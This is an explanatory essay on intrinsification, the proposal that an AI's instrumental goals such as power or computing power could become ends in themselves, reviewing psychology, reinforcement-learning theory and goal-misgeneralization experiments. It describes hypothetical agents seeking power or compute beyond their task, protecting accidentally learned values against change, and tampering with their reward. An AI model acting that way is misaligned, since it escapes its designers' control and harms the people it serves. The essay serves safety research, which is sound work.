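# Intrinsification: how an AI's instrumental goals could become intrinsic

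## What the 2023 proposal says

Intrinsification occurs when an agent that pursued something as a means comes to pursue it for its own sake. Most people, for example, first want money for what it can buy, but some keep accumulating it when they have nothing in particular to spend it on, and by then the money seems to have become the aim. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside proposed in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that this could also happen to AI systems, and that it might leave an AI with goals its makers never chose.

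The proposal relies on a distinction between intrinsic and instrumental goals. An agent pursues an intrinsic goal (also called a "terminal" or "final" goal) for its own sake, as people pursue a hobby they enjoy. It pursues an instrumental goal to help it get something else. A car is an instrumental goal for most buyers, who want a convenient way of getting around. Goal drift is a change over time in an agent's goals, away from those it started with or those its designers gave it. Intrinsification is one way for goals to drift. People's goals also drift when they lose old desires or pick up new tastes from their surroundings.

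Reinforcement learning is a common way of training AI systems. The system tries actions, the training process assigns a number called the reward to what happened, and actions followed by high reward become more likely.

### The argument in steps

Hendrycks and colleagues begin with people and carry the argument over to machines.

1. Some means regularly coincide with reward. When a person buys a thing they wanted, the brain produces a positive reward signal, and having money usually goes along with that experience.
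2. The learner associates the two. Each repetition strengthens the link between money and the signal.
3. The means becomes rewarding alone. Eventually acquiring money sets off the signal whether or not the person buys anything with it.
4. Reinforcement learning resembles this process. People learn which actions and conditions bring pleasure or pain, and an AI model in training finds out which behaviours earn reward and repeats them.
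5. An AI may therefore acquire goals nobody chose. If certain conditions often coincide with the AI achieving its goal, it might begin to seek out those conditions for themselves.

To support the human half of the argument, Hendrycks and colleagues cite brain studies in which receiving money activated the reward system much as pleasant tastes do. No experiment supports the AI half, which depends mostly on step 4, and they cover that step in a few sentences. The two cases are less alike than they seem. In the story about money, the brain's own reward signal begins to respond to something new. In reinforcement learning, the designers usually write the rule that assigns reward, and that rule stays the same whatever patterns the agent learns. Something else inside the trained system would have to play the part that the reward signal plays in step 3, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify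 what that would be.

As an invented example, suppose a company trains an agent to keep a website online, and the agent earns its reward most often when it has spare computing power. At first it acquires computing power because the site needs it. If intrinsification occurred, the agent would end up acquiring computing power for its own sake, in many situations besides running the website.

The 2023 proposal identifies the danger as a lack of control. Some acquired goals might be harmless or even welcome, but developers could neither predict nor choose them, so they could not guarantee that every goal would be good for people. An agent that began loyal could end up pursuing something else with no regard for human wellbeing.

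### Power as the likeliest candidate

Hendrycks and colleagues also apply the idea to power. Control over one's surroundings helps with a very wide range of purposes, so an agent might repeatedly find that gaining power goes along with completing its task and earning reward. They argue that power could then change from an instrumental goal into an intrinsic one, leading the agent to seek power in general, not only the specific forms of control its tasks require. They add that many influential people desire power for its own sake.

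The proposal's evidence on AI systems and power supports only the first half of this. In an experiment at the AI company OpenAI, agents learned to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable objects. The hiders received reward only for evading the seekers, and the seekers only for finding the hiders, yet the hiders learned to build shelters out of the objects. So reinforcement learning can produce instrumental goals that no designer wrote into the reward. The experiment doesn't show whether the hiders would have kept building shelters with no seekers around, which is the question that bears on intrinsification.

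Intrinsification is easy to confuse with two related problems in which the agent keeps its original goal. In the first, the agent games a flawed objective. For example, a boat-racing AI at OpenAI circled to hit the same three targets for points and never finished the race. In the second, the agent seeks power purely as a means to its goal, so in principle it has no use for the power once it no longer helps achieve that goal.

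The proposal also describes other ways goals could drift in groups of agents. Agents might imitate one another, develop goals collectively, or face competition that favours agents with certain goals.

### How far the authors commit themselves

Hendrycks and colleagues call their section on goal drift "the most speculative" in the paper. They say only that intrinsification is "feasible" in AI agents and that agents "might" take up the new goals. They also say that an agent with an unintended goal is not necessarily a problem if people keep enough power to stop it from doing harm.

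Under the 2023 proposal, instrumental goals can become intrinsic in this way only if agents continually adapt to their environments, rather than being left essentially fixed by training. The proposal predicts that they will adapt, because useful agents will have to improve over time and because developers will update them and build new ones with different designs and data. Building new agents is a weaker reason than the need to improve. Replacing one model with another may change the goals at work in the world, but no single agent has come to pursue a means as an end. The condition also leaves a gap, because training is itself a long period of adaptation, during which an agent could in principle intrinsify a goal and then carry it unchanged into use. A model whose internal settings are fixed can also still adapt to the record of its own recent work. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift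 in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) has since looked for intrinsification in this kind of adaptation.

The argument has changed only a little since 2023. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025) gives it twice. The opening chapter reprints the 2023 passages almost word for word, including the phrase "the most speculative". A later chapter rewords the argument and places it under "tail risk", meaning unlikely but very damaging outcomes. The new examples are also about people. A teenager takes up a kind of music to fit in with a group and ends up enjoying it, and a seven-year-old joins the Cub Scouts for the activities and comes to value the pack itself.

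One change of wording matters. In 2023 the means had to "coincide" with reward, whereas in the restatement it regularly "precedes" reward. This claim is narrower and more plausible, since a learner can use an early sign of reward to steer towards it but can do much less with something that merely happens alongside it. Hendrycks also describes the consequence more fully. The acquired goals could take precedence over the ones the designers specified, until the agent no longer pursues the original goals at all. Because this could happen at any time in an agent's working life, he asks for "constant supervision" and not just close attention early in deployment. He is still cautious about comparing brains with AI systems, and claims only "enough similarities to warrant concern".

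The textbook also argues at length that seeking power as a means is often a bad idea. A household robot sent to fetch milk quickly would do better to fetch the milk than to get rich first. Power takes time and risk to acquire, and other agents may retaliate against those who seek it. Hendrycks does not connect this argument with intrinsification, but it is relevant in two ways. If power seldom helps agents with modest tasks, it will seldom precede their rewards, and they will have little chance to learn to associate the two. The argument would be less reassuring about an agent that had already intrinsified power, because that agent would want power even when it didn't help with the task.

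### Forerunners, and the case for letting goals spread

The idea predates the term "intrinsification". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, used the term "subgoal stomp" for a subgoal that replaces the goal it was meant to serve. The *Subgoal stomp* reference entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, gives the example of a person who sets out to get rich to live better but, after years of hard effort, cares only about money and takes little pleasure in what it buys.

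The same entry includes the objection that a sufficiently intelligent AI would not allow its intrinsic goals to change, because most changes would make its present goals less likely to be fulfilled. This objection has some force for an agent that can inspect its own learning and intervene in it, but much less for one that cannot. An agent whose goals change through learning may never have a chance to refuse the change, just as the workaholic in the example presumably never decided to stop caring about the good life.

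*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) had already described the mechanism more fully. It listed several ways in which the effective goals of an advanced AI could change, and called one of them motivation drift. Herd and Read's group explain that a mammal's brain releases dopamine when the animal satisfies a current goal, such as finding food when hungry, and that this strengthens the actions that led there. New things, even abstract concepts, can also acquire "direct reinforcement value", because whatever predicts a rewarding outcome becomes rewarding itself, and people start to pursue it. Money is one of their examples, and they observe that people pursue wealth and even stamp collections while their neighbours go hungry.

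The obvious remedy is for designers to fix the agent's goals permanently and forbid it to treat a predictor of reward as a goal. Each time the agent considered acquiring money, it would have to work out what the money would lead to and how far that would serve the fixed goals. Intrinsification could not start, because only the fixed goals would have value in themselves.

Herd and colleagues then describe a drawback of fixed goals. A fixed goal has to be stated in terms of the agent's picture of the world, and a learning agent keeps revising that picture. They borrow the example of an AI built to produce as many diamonds as possible. Its designers define a diamond by its arrangement of carbon atoms. After the agent learns about quarks and deeper layers of physics, it may misread that definition, even though it looked exact. The problem is far worse for human happiness, because nobody has a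 physical description of it. An agent might set out to make people happy in ordinary ways and later conclude that forcibly giving them heroin fits the definition better. Herd and colleagues use the term "representation drift" for this change in the meaning of a fixed goal.

People seem to suffer less from this, and Herd and colleagues suggest that intrinsification is the reason. They discuss a Christian who loses their faith but still believes in helping the poor. Helping the poor began as a way to follow God's word and reach the afterlife. Over time the person came to value it for its own sake, so they kept that value after losing their faith and found new justifications for it. If all their values had depended on one fixed top-level goal, a change of mind about religion could have eliminated them all.

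Fixed goals also require vastly more computation, because the agent must work through the full chain of consequences for every action and line of thought instead of relying on a learned sense of what has worked before. This could put an agent built the safe way at a severe disadvantage against one built the associative way. The associative design has a further risk, since an agent that can attach value to new things may learn to value tampering with its own reward. Herd and colleagues present the choice between the two designs as a dilemma and do not resolve it.

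Their chapter complicates the 2023 proposal more than it supports it. It describes the same process in more detail but, like the proposal, relies on an analogy with the brain, so it adds no independent evidence that AI systems do this. It does make intrinsification harder to treat as simply a defect. An agent that came to value checking with its operators for its own sake would also be an example, and possibly safer than one that checked only while checking seemed useful.

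### Two marks of an intrinsic goal

To find out whether intrinsification happens, researchers need a way to recognise an intrinsic goal by observing an AI. The first sign is that the AI keeps pursuing something after it is no longer useful. *Rogue AIs*, a study page on the textbook's website, describes intrinsification this way, with an AI seeking out the conditions "regardless of the original goals". The website agent would show this sign if it kept acquiring computing power after the company had closed the site and told the agent so.

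That could still be habit. A person who has moved house may turn into the old street on the way home from work without wanting to go there. The second mark is therefore that the agent finds new ways to get the thing. If the company closed the account the agent used to rent computing power, an agent acting from habit would stop there, while an agent with a goal would look for another supplier. This mark is not enough alone either, because an agent that wants computing power only as a means will also look for another supplier as long as the site needs it. The two marks are telling in combination, when the agent finds new ways to get something that no longer serves any of its other goals.

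Even the combination can mislead if what the agent seeks could be useful later. When TurnTrout, the pen name of the AI researcher Alex Turner, suggested that AI agents might prefer power intrinsically, the writer gwern replied that such a drive looks like the ordinary instrumental kind. An agent that sets aside savings or spare computing power with no plan for them may be prudent, like someone who buys insurance. A fair test has to remove the later uses as well as the present one, and give the agent enough information to tell that they are gone.

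## How a means becomes an end in people

The 2023 argument starts from an old claim about people. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill defended the view that people ultimately desire only happiness, so he had to account for people who want money or virtue for their own sake. He explained this by association. At first, money is no more desirable in itself than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people want it for what it buys. Because it keeps leading to things that please them, they come to want it directly. As evidence, Mill observed that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing as the desires that money might satisfy fade.

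The growth of the desire for money is more telling than its strength. A strong wish to keep money could simply be caution about the future, but people have less to be cautious about as their other wants shrink. Mill appeals to common knowledge here and documents no cases.

He also distinguished money from power. People value power mainly because it helps them get other things, but having it also brings some immediate pleasure that at least seems natural to it. Money has no such pleasure of its own. This makes money the clearer example of a means becoming an end, since someone who loves power may have enjoyed it from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that many influential people desire power for its own sake, but those people may have first wanted it as a means or always enjoyed it.

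In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore accused Mill of a "naked and glaring contradiction" for holding that people desire only pleasure and also that they desire money "in and for itself". Mill had reconciled the two claims by saying that money becomes part of the miser's happiness, as music is part of a music lover's. The miser's goal counts as intrinsified if he no longer cares what the money will buy. One could still call the money a means to the pleasure of owning it, but then music would also be a means to the music lover's pleasure, and nothing except pleasure could ever be an intrinsic goal.

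Mill saw that habit can look like desire. He wrote that people keep doing many things they first did for a reason, sometimes against their considered preference, and that "we may will from habit what we no longer desire for itself".

### Allport's independent motives

The American psychologist Gordon Allport named this idea functional autonomy in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He was arguing against colleagues who traced every adult interest back to a few inborn drives such as hunger and sex. He agreed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but he thought they no longer depend on them, just as a grown tree no longer depends on its seed for food.

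Most of his cases come from everyday life. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living becomes a rich banker and still longs for the sea. A workman cannot bring himself to do sloppy work, even when his high standards cost him money. The fullest case is a mother who at first looks after an unwanted child because she fears the neighbours and the law, and perhaps because she hopes for support in old age. She comes to love the child, and years later she stands by him even though he is a disgrace and a drain on her and none of her original motives remain.

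Association is not the only way to explain these stories. The sailor's job may have given him time to discover that he liked the sea. A student who becomes absorbed in a required course may have found a subject that would have absorbed them however they came across it. On these explanations, the person still gains an intrinsic goal, but without the spread of value from reward to means that the 2023 argument needs. The miser is harder to explain this way, because there is little to discover about coins that would make someone value them for their own sake.

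Allport also cited experiments:

- Rats that would learn a task only when hungry often went on performing it when they were full.
- Rats trained on a long, difficult path kept taking it for a time, even after they had learned a short and easy one.
- An experimenter twice put collodion, a substance that made rats clean their ears, on the animals' ears. A month after the start the ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats still made a great many cleaning movements.
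- Workers who had speeded up for special incentives kept up the faster pace after the incentives ended.

In all four cases the behaviour outlasted its purpose. Habit is enough to explain this, because the rats repeated a movement or a route they already knew, the workers kept to a tempo, and none of them found a new way to get something. Allport himself used the phrase "old and useless habits" when describing the rats.

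The psychologist William McDougall had already raised a good objection to this kind of theory. If practising a means turns it into a motive, people should feel a growing urge to walk and to get dressed, having done both thousands of times. Allport conceded the point and narrowed his claim, saying that a skill motivates a person only while it is incomplete. A child learning to walk will walk for the sake of it, and a new driver is eager to master the car, but once the skill is automatic it goes back to serving other purposes. Interests such as art and science last because nobody finishes them. The same could be true of getting rich, though Allport doesn't say so.

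Allport's correction fits poorly with Mill's account. If association makes people want a means for its own sake, they should want it more after it has led to reward ten thousand times than after a hundred. But on Allport's revised view, long practice can remove the desire altogether.

### Learned rewards and how they fade

Laboratory work on animals gives a more exact account of association. A conditioned reinforcer is something that rewards behaviour because it has repeatedly come with something already rewarding. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; republished by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), the psychologist B. F. Skinner describes a light that comes on each time a hungry pigeon receives food. Eventually the light alone will reward the pigeon for a new action, just as food would. The effect grows with the number of pairings and requires the food to follow soon after the light.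 If the food stops altogether, the light quickly loses its power, a process called extinction.

Fred Keller and William Schoenfeld describe a demonstration in their 1950 textbook, republished by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2014). A rat has learned to press a bar, which makes a click and delivers a pellet of food. The experimenter then removes both the click and the food, and the rat almost stops pressing. Next the experimenter restores only the click. The rat immediately starts pressing again, so the click must be rewarding it. After a while the pressing dies away again.

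Animals seem to need such signals when a reward comes late. Keller and Schoenfeld describe an experiment in which six groups of hungry animals had to choose between black and white to get food. The food came zero to ten seconds after the choice, and the experimenter removed, as far as possible, any signals in between. The animals learned more slowly the longer the delay, and at ten seconds they never did better than chance. People work for rewards that are months away, and Skinner thought they could do so only because the events in between had become rewarding.

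Money is a special case because it has been paired with many different rewards. A signal for food has little effect on an animal that has just eaten, but money keeps its effect because people nearly always lack something it could buy. Skinner called such things generalized reinforcers and included attention, approval and the submission of other people among them. He wrote of people who "control for the sake of control". He also suspected that some of the pleasure of making things happen is inborn, since a baby enjoys a rattle that has never led to food. Mill had a similar difficulty with power, which seemed to be pleasant in itself, and evolution might explain why.

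The standing objection to Allport is based on extinction: if a motive fades once its payoff stops, it depended on the payoff all along and just took time to fade. The rat's click looks like a case of this. Some of Allport's own evidence does too, since his rats kept to the long path only "for a time", and a mollusc he mentions kept up the rhythm of the tides for only a few days after it was taken from the beach.

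Allport knew that ordinary conditioned responses die out, but he argued that a single accident or bereavement can leave a person with a phobia for life. Later work supports him on fear. Young and Brown note in *Drives*, an encyclopedia entry on motivation, that critics once thought learned anxieties too short-lived to explain lasting human behaviour. Experiments with very unpleasant stimuli countered this objection, and two of the researchers involved suggested that some of these fears may never disappear completely. But lasting fears may not tell us much about the desire for money, because each time people avoid the thing they dread, their anxiety drops and the relief rewards the avoidance.

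Judson Brown, who wrote the entry's part on learned motives, describes a way to connect the two cases. People may learn to feel anxious when they lack money, and earning some brings relief. Such a miser would still want money as a means to peace of mind. This plausibly describes some misers, and it would also explain why a large fortune does not satisfy them, if the anxiety comes back.

A motive can last a long time without having become an end in itself. According to Skinner, behaviour with a long history of reward fades slowly once the reward stops, and behaviour that was rewarded only occasionally fades even more slowly. After training on some schedules, a pigeon will respond as many as 10,000 times without reward before it more or less stops. A miser who hoards for thirty years could therefore be losing the habit very slowly. His money also still buys bread now and then, and this kind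 of occasional reward makes behaviour most persistent.

A desire that grew after its payoff had ended would be much harder to explain by extinction. Mill and Allport both say that the love of money grows in this way, but neither measured it. Skinner goes further and says that a miser may starve rather than part with money. Such a case would be close to decisive, because the miser would be giving up what money is supposed to secure, but Skinner doesn't describe an actual one.

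The objection also assumes that an intrinsic goal has to be permanent, which seems wrong, since people lose interest in hobbies they once enjoyed for their own sake. A purely instrumental goal ends when the person learns that it no longer serves its purpose. Someone saving foreign coins for a trip will stop as soon as they learn that the country has withdrawn the coins, without first having to try and fail to spend them many times. If they fully understood that the coins were worthless and still wanted more of them, even for only a year, the wanting would not be instrumental during that year. The animal experiments can't easily distinguish a goal that has become intrinsic from an instrumental one that persists because the animal hasn't yet learned that the food has stopped, since researchers can't tell the animal this directly.

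### What a brain response to money shows

The brain studies that Hendrycks and colleagues cite show that the brain responds to money as something good. They don't show that anyone wants money for itself, because the brain should respond the same way to a useful means. A person who has just won twenty pounds has good reason to be pleased, whether they love money itself or only want to spend it on dinner.

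The reward system also responds to things people are unlikely to value for their own sake. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, note that people can value a new and abstract outcome just because it is their current goal, and that learning from such outcomes draws on reward circuits deep in the brain. The outcome need not have been paired with food or money before. In their own experiments, for example, the goal is an abstract picture labelled "Goal". People learn from getting the right picture, but presumably they don't want more of these pictures after the experiment ends.

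A more informative brain study would pay people in a currency, convince them that it had become worthless, and then check whether receiving it still produced the brain response. Even if it did, the response could reflect a leftover association that doesn't affect what people choose, so the study would also have to test whether they would work for the worthless currency.

### Storing a goal as a rule

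The experiments suggest how a person might come to value a goal independently of the reasons for adopting it. Molinaro and Collins propose that a person pursuing a new goal first has to hold it in working memory, the small store of things one can keep in mind at once, and compare each outcome with it. This leaves less capacity for learning. If the goal stays the same for long enough, the person reduces it to a simple rule, such as "purple pictures are good", and moves the rule into long-term memory. From then on the rule assigns value automatically. Molinaro and Collins call this process reward function compression.

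Participants had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six images. In some blocks a correct answer earned a point, and in others it produced a goal picture, which participants had to tell apart from a "nongoal" picture. The first experiment, with 54 people in the analysis, varied the number of goal pictures in a block from one to four. Participants learned less well as the number rose, although only one pair of pictures mattered on any trial. Even with a single goal picture, they learned less well than with points.

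The second experiment kept the number of pictures constant, because more pictures might simply have caused more confusion. Its 51 participants saw shapes that differed in form, colour and filling. In some blocks one feature was enough to identify the goals, for example when every goal shape was filled in. In others participants had to consider all three features. They learned significantly better when one feature was enough. In both experiments, participants who "collected" their rewards faster in one condition than in another also tended to learn better in it, as one would expect if recognising success had become automatic.

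This is good evidence that people look for a short rule that tells them when they have succeeded, and that having one helps. The move into long-term memory is more of an inference, based partly on the reaction times and computer models of the task. Neither experiment shows intrinsification, because the goal pictures remained the goals throughout each block. To test for that, the experimenters would have to let people learn the rule, tell them that filled shapes no longer counted, and see whether they still went after filled shapes when doing so left them worse off.

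Still, compression would give a mind a reason to let means become ends. Working out afresh why something is worth having takes a lot of effort, as Herd and colleagues argued about AI, and using a stored rule takes little, but the rule leaves out the reasons. If this is how means become ends, the best candidates are things that people pursue consistently and can recognise at a glance, such as money. Skinner remarked that payment in money makes it unusually clear what one's behaviour has achieved, whereas affection and approval seldom make it so clear.

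### Whether the distinction holds

The difference between intrinsic and instrumental goals may be one of degree, rather than the sharp division assumed so far. A child starts with a few simple wants and finds ways to satisfy them. Some of those ways become wants themselves, which then call for further strategies, and the process continues into adult life. On this view, no goal is intrinsic by nature. Some goals are just older, have more influence over the rest and are harder to replace. Intrinsification would then be the ordinary way in which people come to have values, and it would have no definite moment of completion.

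Ordinary motives are hard to sort into means and ends. Brown describes a man who works hard, wins his boss's praise, gets a rise, buys a car, gets a date because of the car and so defeats a rival. Any of these might be his goal, and Brown sees no clear way to tell which. Brown also takes seriously the possibility that people never learn new motives, only actions that society keeps rewarding. On this view, a secretary doesn't need a drive to type in order to keep typing.

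But if strategies generally became values, far more people would love their jobs. Many people work for pay for decades and would still quit if the pay stopped. One could answer that work also brings boredom and tiredness, which might cancel its association with pay, or, as Allport held, that a routine stops being motivating once it is mastered. On either explanation, turning a means into an end takes more than repetition. People also sometimes love an activity the first time they try it, before it has been a means to anything else.

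Beliefs also affect instrumental and intrinsic goals differently. Suppose two people run every morning, one for their health and the other because they love running. Both then learn that running is harming their health. The first has lost the reason to run and will probably take up something else. The second may stop too, if the harm is bad enough, but will miss it. An instrumental goal depends on a belief that it will lead to something else, so it can be mistaken in a way that a love of running cannot. This difference is real even if many people run for both reasons.

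The distinction between valuing something as a means and valuing it as an end can still be kept in mixed and half-changed cases. A subgoal can be sticky and survive for a while after the person has stopped believing in it, or return whenever they are tired or distracted. A retired accountant who still checks the price of everything may be acting from habit, from a belief about the future that they have never re-examined, or from a real fondness for thrift. Showing them that they have more than enough money for the rest of their life would remove the mistaken belief, and their behaviour afterwards would help to distinguish habit from fondness.

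## How training could turn a means into an end

The studies of people and animals don't make clear exactly what changes when a means becomes an end. Reinforcement learning allows a more precise account because it separates two quantities that people treat as one in everyday talk about wanting things.

### Reward and value

Reward depends only on what just happened, whereas the value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from it. Suppose an agent picks up a key and uses it to open a chest, which earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns any reward. Holding the key then has a reward of 0 and a value of 1.

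Many training methods estimate values by trial and error. After each attempt, the learning process moves the estimate towards what actually followed, by a fraction called the learning rate. With a rate of 0.5 and a first estimate of 0, the estimated value of holding the key is 0.5 after one chest, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and it keeps approaching 1. This estimate is an obvious candidate for the part missing from the 2023 proposal, something inside the trained system that responds to a means as if it were rewarding.

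Now suppose the chests no longer contain rewards. If learning continues at the same rate, each empty chest halves the estimate, from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. This is much like the extinction of a learned behavior in animals. If learning has stopped, the estimate stays at 1 however many empty chests the agent opens.

Neither outcome is clearly a new intrinsic goal. If the estimate falls, the key was valuable to the agent only because of the chests. If it stays at 1, the agent may keep collecting keys, but the estimate is still a prediction of reward, now a false one. However, the estimate doesn't record why the key was worth having, so an agent that always heads for the highest estimate would treat the key just like something that gave a reward of 1 in itself.

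### What reward strengthens

Alex Turner wrote *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) the year before the proposal appeared, and for a different purpose. He argued that many people misunderstood what reward does when they expected very capable agents trained by reinforcement learning to seek reward itself, perhaps by seizing control of whatever delivers it.

In one of his examples, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press triggers credit assignment, the step in learning that decides which earlier computations to strengthen. Just before the press, the AI was recognising trash, gripping it and dropping it in the can, so credit assignment strengthens the computations behind those steps, and not thoughts about the button, which played no part. The AI may later find out what the button does, but its training has given it no reason to want the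 button pressed.

Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not eventually produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected for the spread of genes and produced people who mostly care about other things. Selection for reward also selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that go to red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Turner allows that capable agents may care about reward to a lesser degree.

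This supports an important part of the 2023 proposal. If Turner is right, agents come to value things that went along with reward, including useful means. The reward for opening a chest strengthens both the search for keys and the search for chests, because both came before it. *Shard Theory*, an overview of a research programme based on the same idea, predicts that simple agents will learn many such stand-ins for reward at once. Picking up keys would last because it reliably helps, while random twitches that happen to precede a reward should fade because they precede failures just as often.

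But Turner's argument also challenges the proposal, because there may be no original goal to drift from. The designers try to express their goal in the reward, but the agent has only whatever the reward strengthened. If its pursuit of keys and its pursuit of chests developed in parallel, the agent never wanted keys for the sake of chests, and no instrumental goal became intrinsic. The result would be just as unwelcome to the designers, but they would have to look for its cause early in training rather than in the agent's long use afterwards.

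The argument also supports the objection that a capable agent would not let its goals change. If Turner's trash-collecting AI could foresee that pressing its own button would make it care about the button, it would leave the button alone, because otherwise the trash would stay on the floor. *Shard Theory* gives the human example of a student who turns down the best law school, despite the money it would lead to, because they dislike their own egotism and expect life there to make it worse. An agent with such foresight might avoid experiences likely to turn its means into ends.

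An AI with foresight would, however, protect whatever values it already had, which could include a fondness for keys that it picked up while it was too simple to notice. If foresight developed late in training, it would then preserve values learned by accident rather than prevent them. This is all still theory. Turner's essay reports no experiments, and the overview concedes that shard theory is "probably not going to pan out".

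### How far Turner's argument reaches

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods adjust an agent's policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, directly from rewards, without building a model of the world to plan with. An agent that instead plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward could well pursue reward.

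It is less clear how this applies to language models, because they learn from vast amounts of text, some of it about rewards and training, before any reinforcement learning begins. A thought such as "this answer will score well" could therefore be present when reinforcement learning starts, and the first reward could strengthen it. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. In 2025 he conceded that he had not understood that pretraining would allow such thoughts so early, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them. He still thinks only experiments can settle the question.

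Gwern objects that Turner's argument fails even for the methods Turner limited it to, because a training method that does not itself aim at reward can still produce an agent that does. Suppose a simple network with no memory learns to choose the left of two levers because that lever gives a reward. If the experimenter ends the training and swaps the levers, the network will keep choosing left. Now suppose the same method is used to train a network that remembers its past rewards, and the levers are swapped from time to time. After a swap, this network chooses the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, without any further training.

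The second network treats the left lever purely as a means. Reward may be its only intrinsic goal, so that it doesn't value anything that used to lead to reward for its own sake. Such an agent could be dangerous for other reasons, but it would not have the problem that Hendrycks and colleagues described. Whether an agent keeps pursuing an old means may therefore depend on whether it can tell from recent experience that the means has stopped working, and on whether its training ever gave it a reason to check.

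### Keys, chests and shields

In one of the experiments closest to intrinsification in trained agents, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in randomly generated mazes containing keys and chests (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful.

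The researchers then reversed the ratio of keys to chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half of the keys were useless and the detours delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because they gave it more frequent guidance than chests did.

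This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found another example in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent moved around a grid with five apples, five monsters and five shields. It received a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for colliding with a monster, unless it was carrying a shield, in which case the collision destroyed both the monster and the shield. Picking up a shield never earned a reward.

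The agent trained in games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. Shah and colleagues then let it play for 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters early on but kept collecting shields afterwards, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on games of 100 or 200 steps, by contrast, picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random once the monsters were gone.

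The shield experiment is the better test of the two because the agent could see the whole grid and so had the information that no monsters were left. In both experiments, the agents did more than repeat fixed movements, since they reached keys and shields in layouts they had not seen before. Even language models show a slight tendency to collect useless items. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that one still picked up a useless key in 17% of runs.

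But the results don't show that a means became an end. During training, "collect every key" earned almost as much reward as "collect the keys you need", so there was little pressure on the agent to learn the difference. It may never have distinguished useful keys from useless ones, and its attempts to reach the pictures on the screen make this more likely. When Shah and colleagues say an agent has a goal, they mean only that its behaviour fits that goal, whether or not it represents the goal internally or has any "desire" to pursue it.

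Neither group showed a change over time either. To look for one, researchers could save copies of an agent throughout its training and test each copy with more keys than it needs. If intrinsification occurred, earlier copies should leave the extra keys alone and later ones should collect them. If even the first competent copy collected every key, the agent probably never treated keys as a means.

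Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that learned values act like the brain's reward signal. They trained an agent to run through game levels to a coin, which was always beside a wall at the far right. The agent had two parts, a critic that estimated values and an actor that used those estimates in training to learn which actions to take. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there, and the highest were just before the wall. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, it should have stopped at the wall, but it ran straight through all 114 times it got there. In this agent, at least, a high learned value did not make something the actor's goal.

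The tested agents had all stopped learning, so this kind of failure can happen without the continued adaptation after training that the 2023 proposal makes a condition of drift. Continued learning may even correct it, as it did for the value of the key. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent that never stopped learning earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. It first became good enough at chopping to destroy nearly all of them, went through a long period of almost no reward, and then learned to leave trees alone when they were scarce. But when the researchers made regrowth impossible once the last tree was gone, the agent never recovered, because it no longer had a chance to do better.

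### Training against the mistake

If agents collect useless keys because they never encountered any in training, the obvious remedy is to include some. A small number of corrective examples can be enough. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why including a small number of levels with surplus keys might also fail to remove the fault. Ordinary training aims for a high average score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and surplus keys appear in 1% of the levels, an agent that fails those levels completely loses at most 0.01 from its average. Training that accepts any average within 0.01 of the best may therefore leave the fault in place.

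Abdel Sadek and colleagues' alternative relies on regret, the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best score anyone could get there. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and trains it on those. An agent that pursues keys at the expense of chests has high regret wherever keys are plentiful, so the adversary trains it more and more on those levels. The researchers proved that an agent within a small margin of the best possible result against a perfect adversary will also be within that margin of the best average score on any mix of the available levels. The designers don't have to know in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn, but they need a reward that is correct even in unusual levels and a way for the adversary to produce those levels.

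The group tested this on a rebuilt version of the key game. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a few had 10 keys and 3 chests. Ordinary training led to the wrong goal until about 10% of levels had surplus keys. The most flexible adversary, when it could calculate the best possible score exactly, prevented the failure even when only one level in 100,000 had surplus keys.

In practice, an adversary usually has to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own past results. With this estimate, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in the key game. Where chests were scarce, the agent rarely scored well by chance, so the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done. The method is promising but weakest where an agent has never come across the right behaviour.

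### When the reward function makes the mistake

In the key and shield experiments, the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong thing from it. The reward itself can also be wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies reward functions that treat a means as an end, and shows that even a slight error of this kind can be disastrous.

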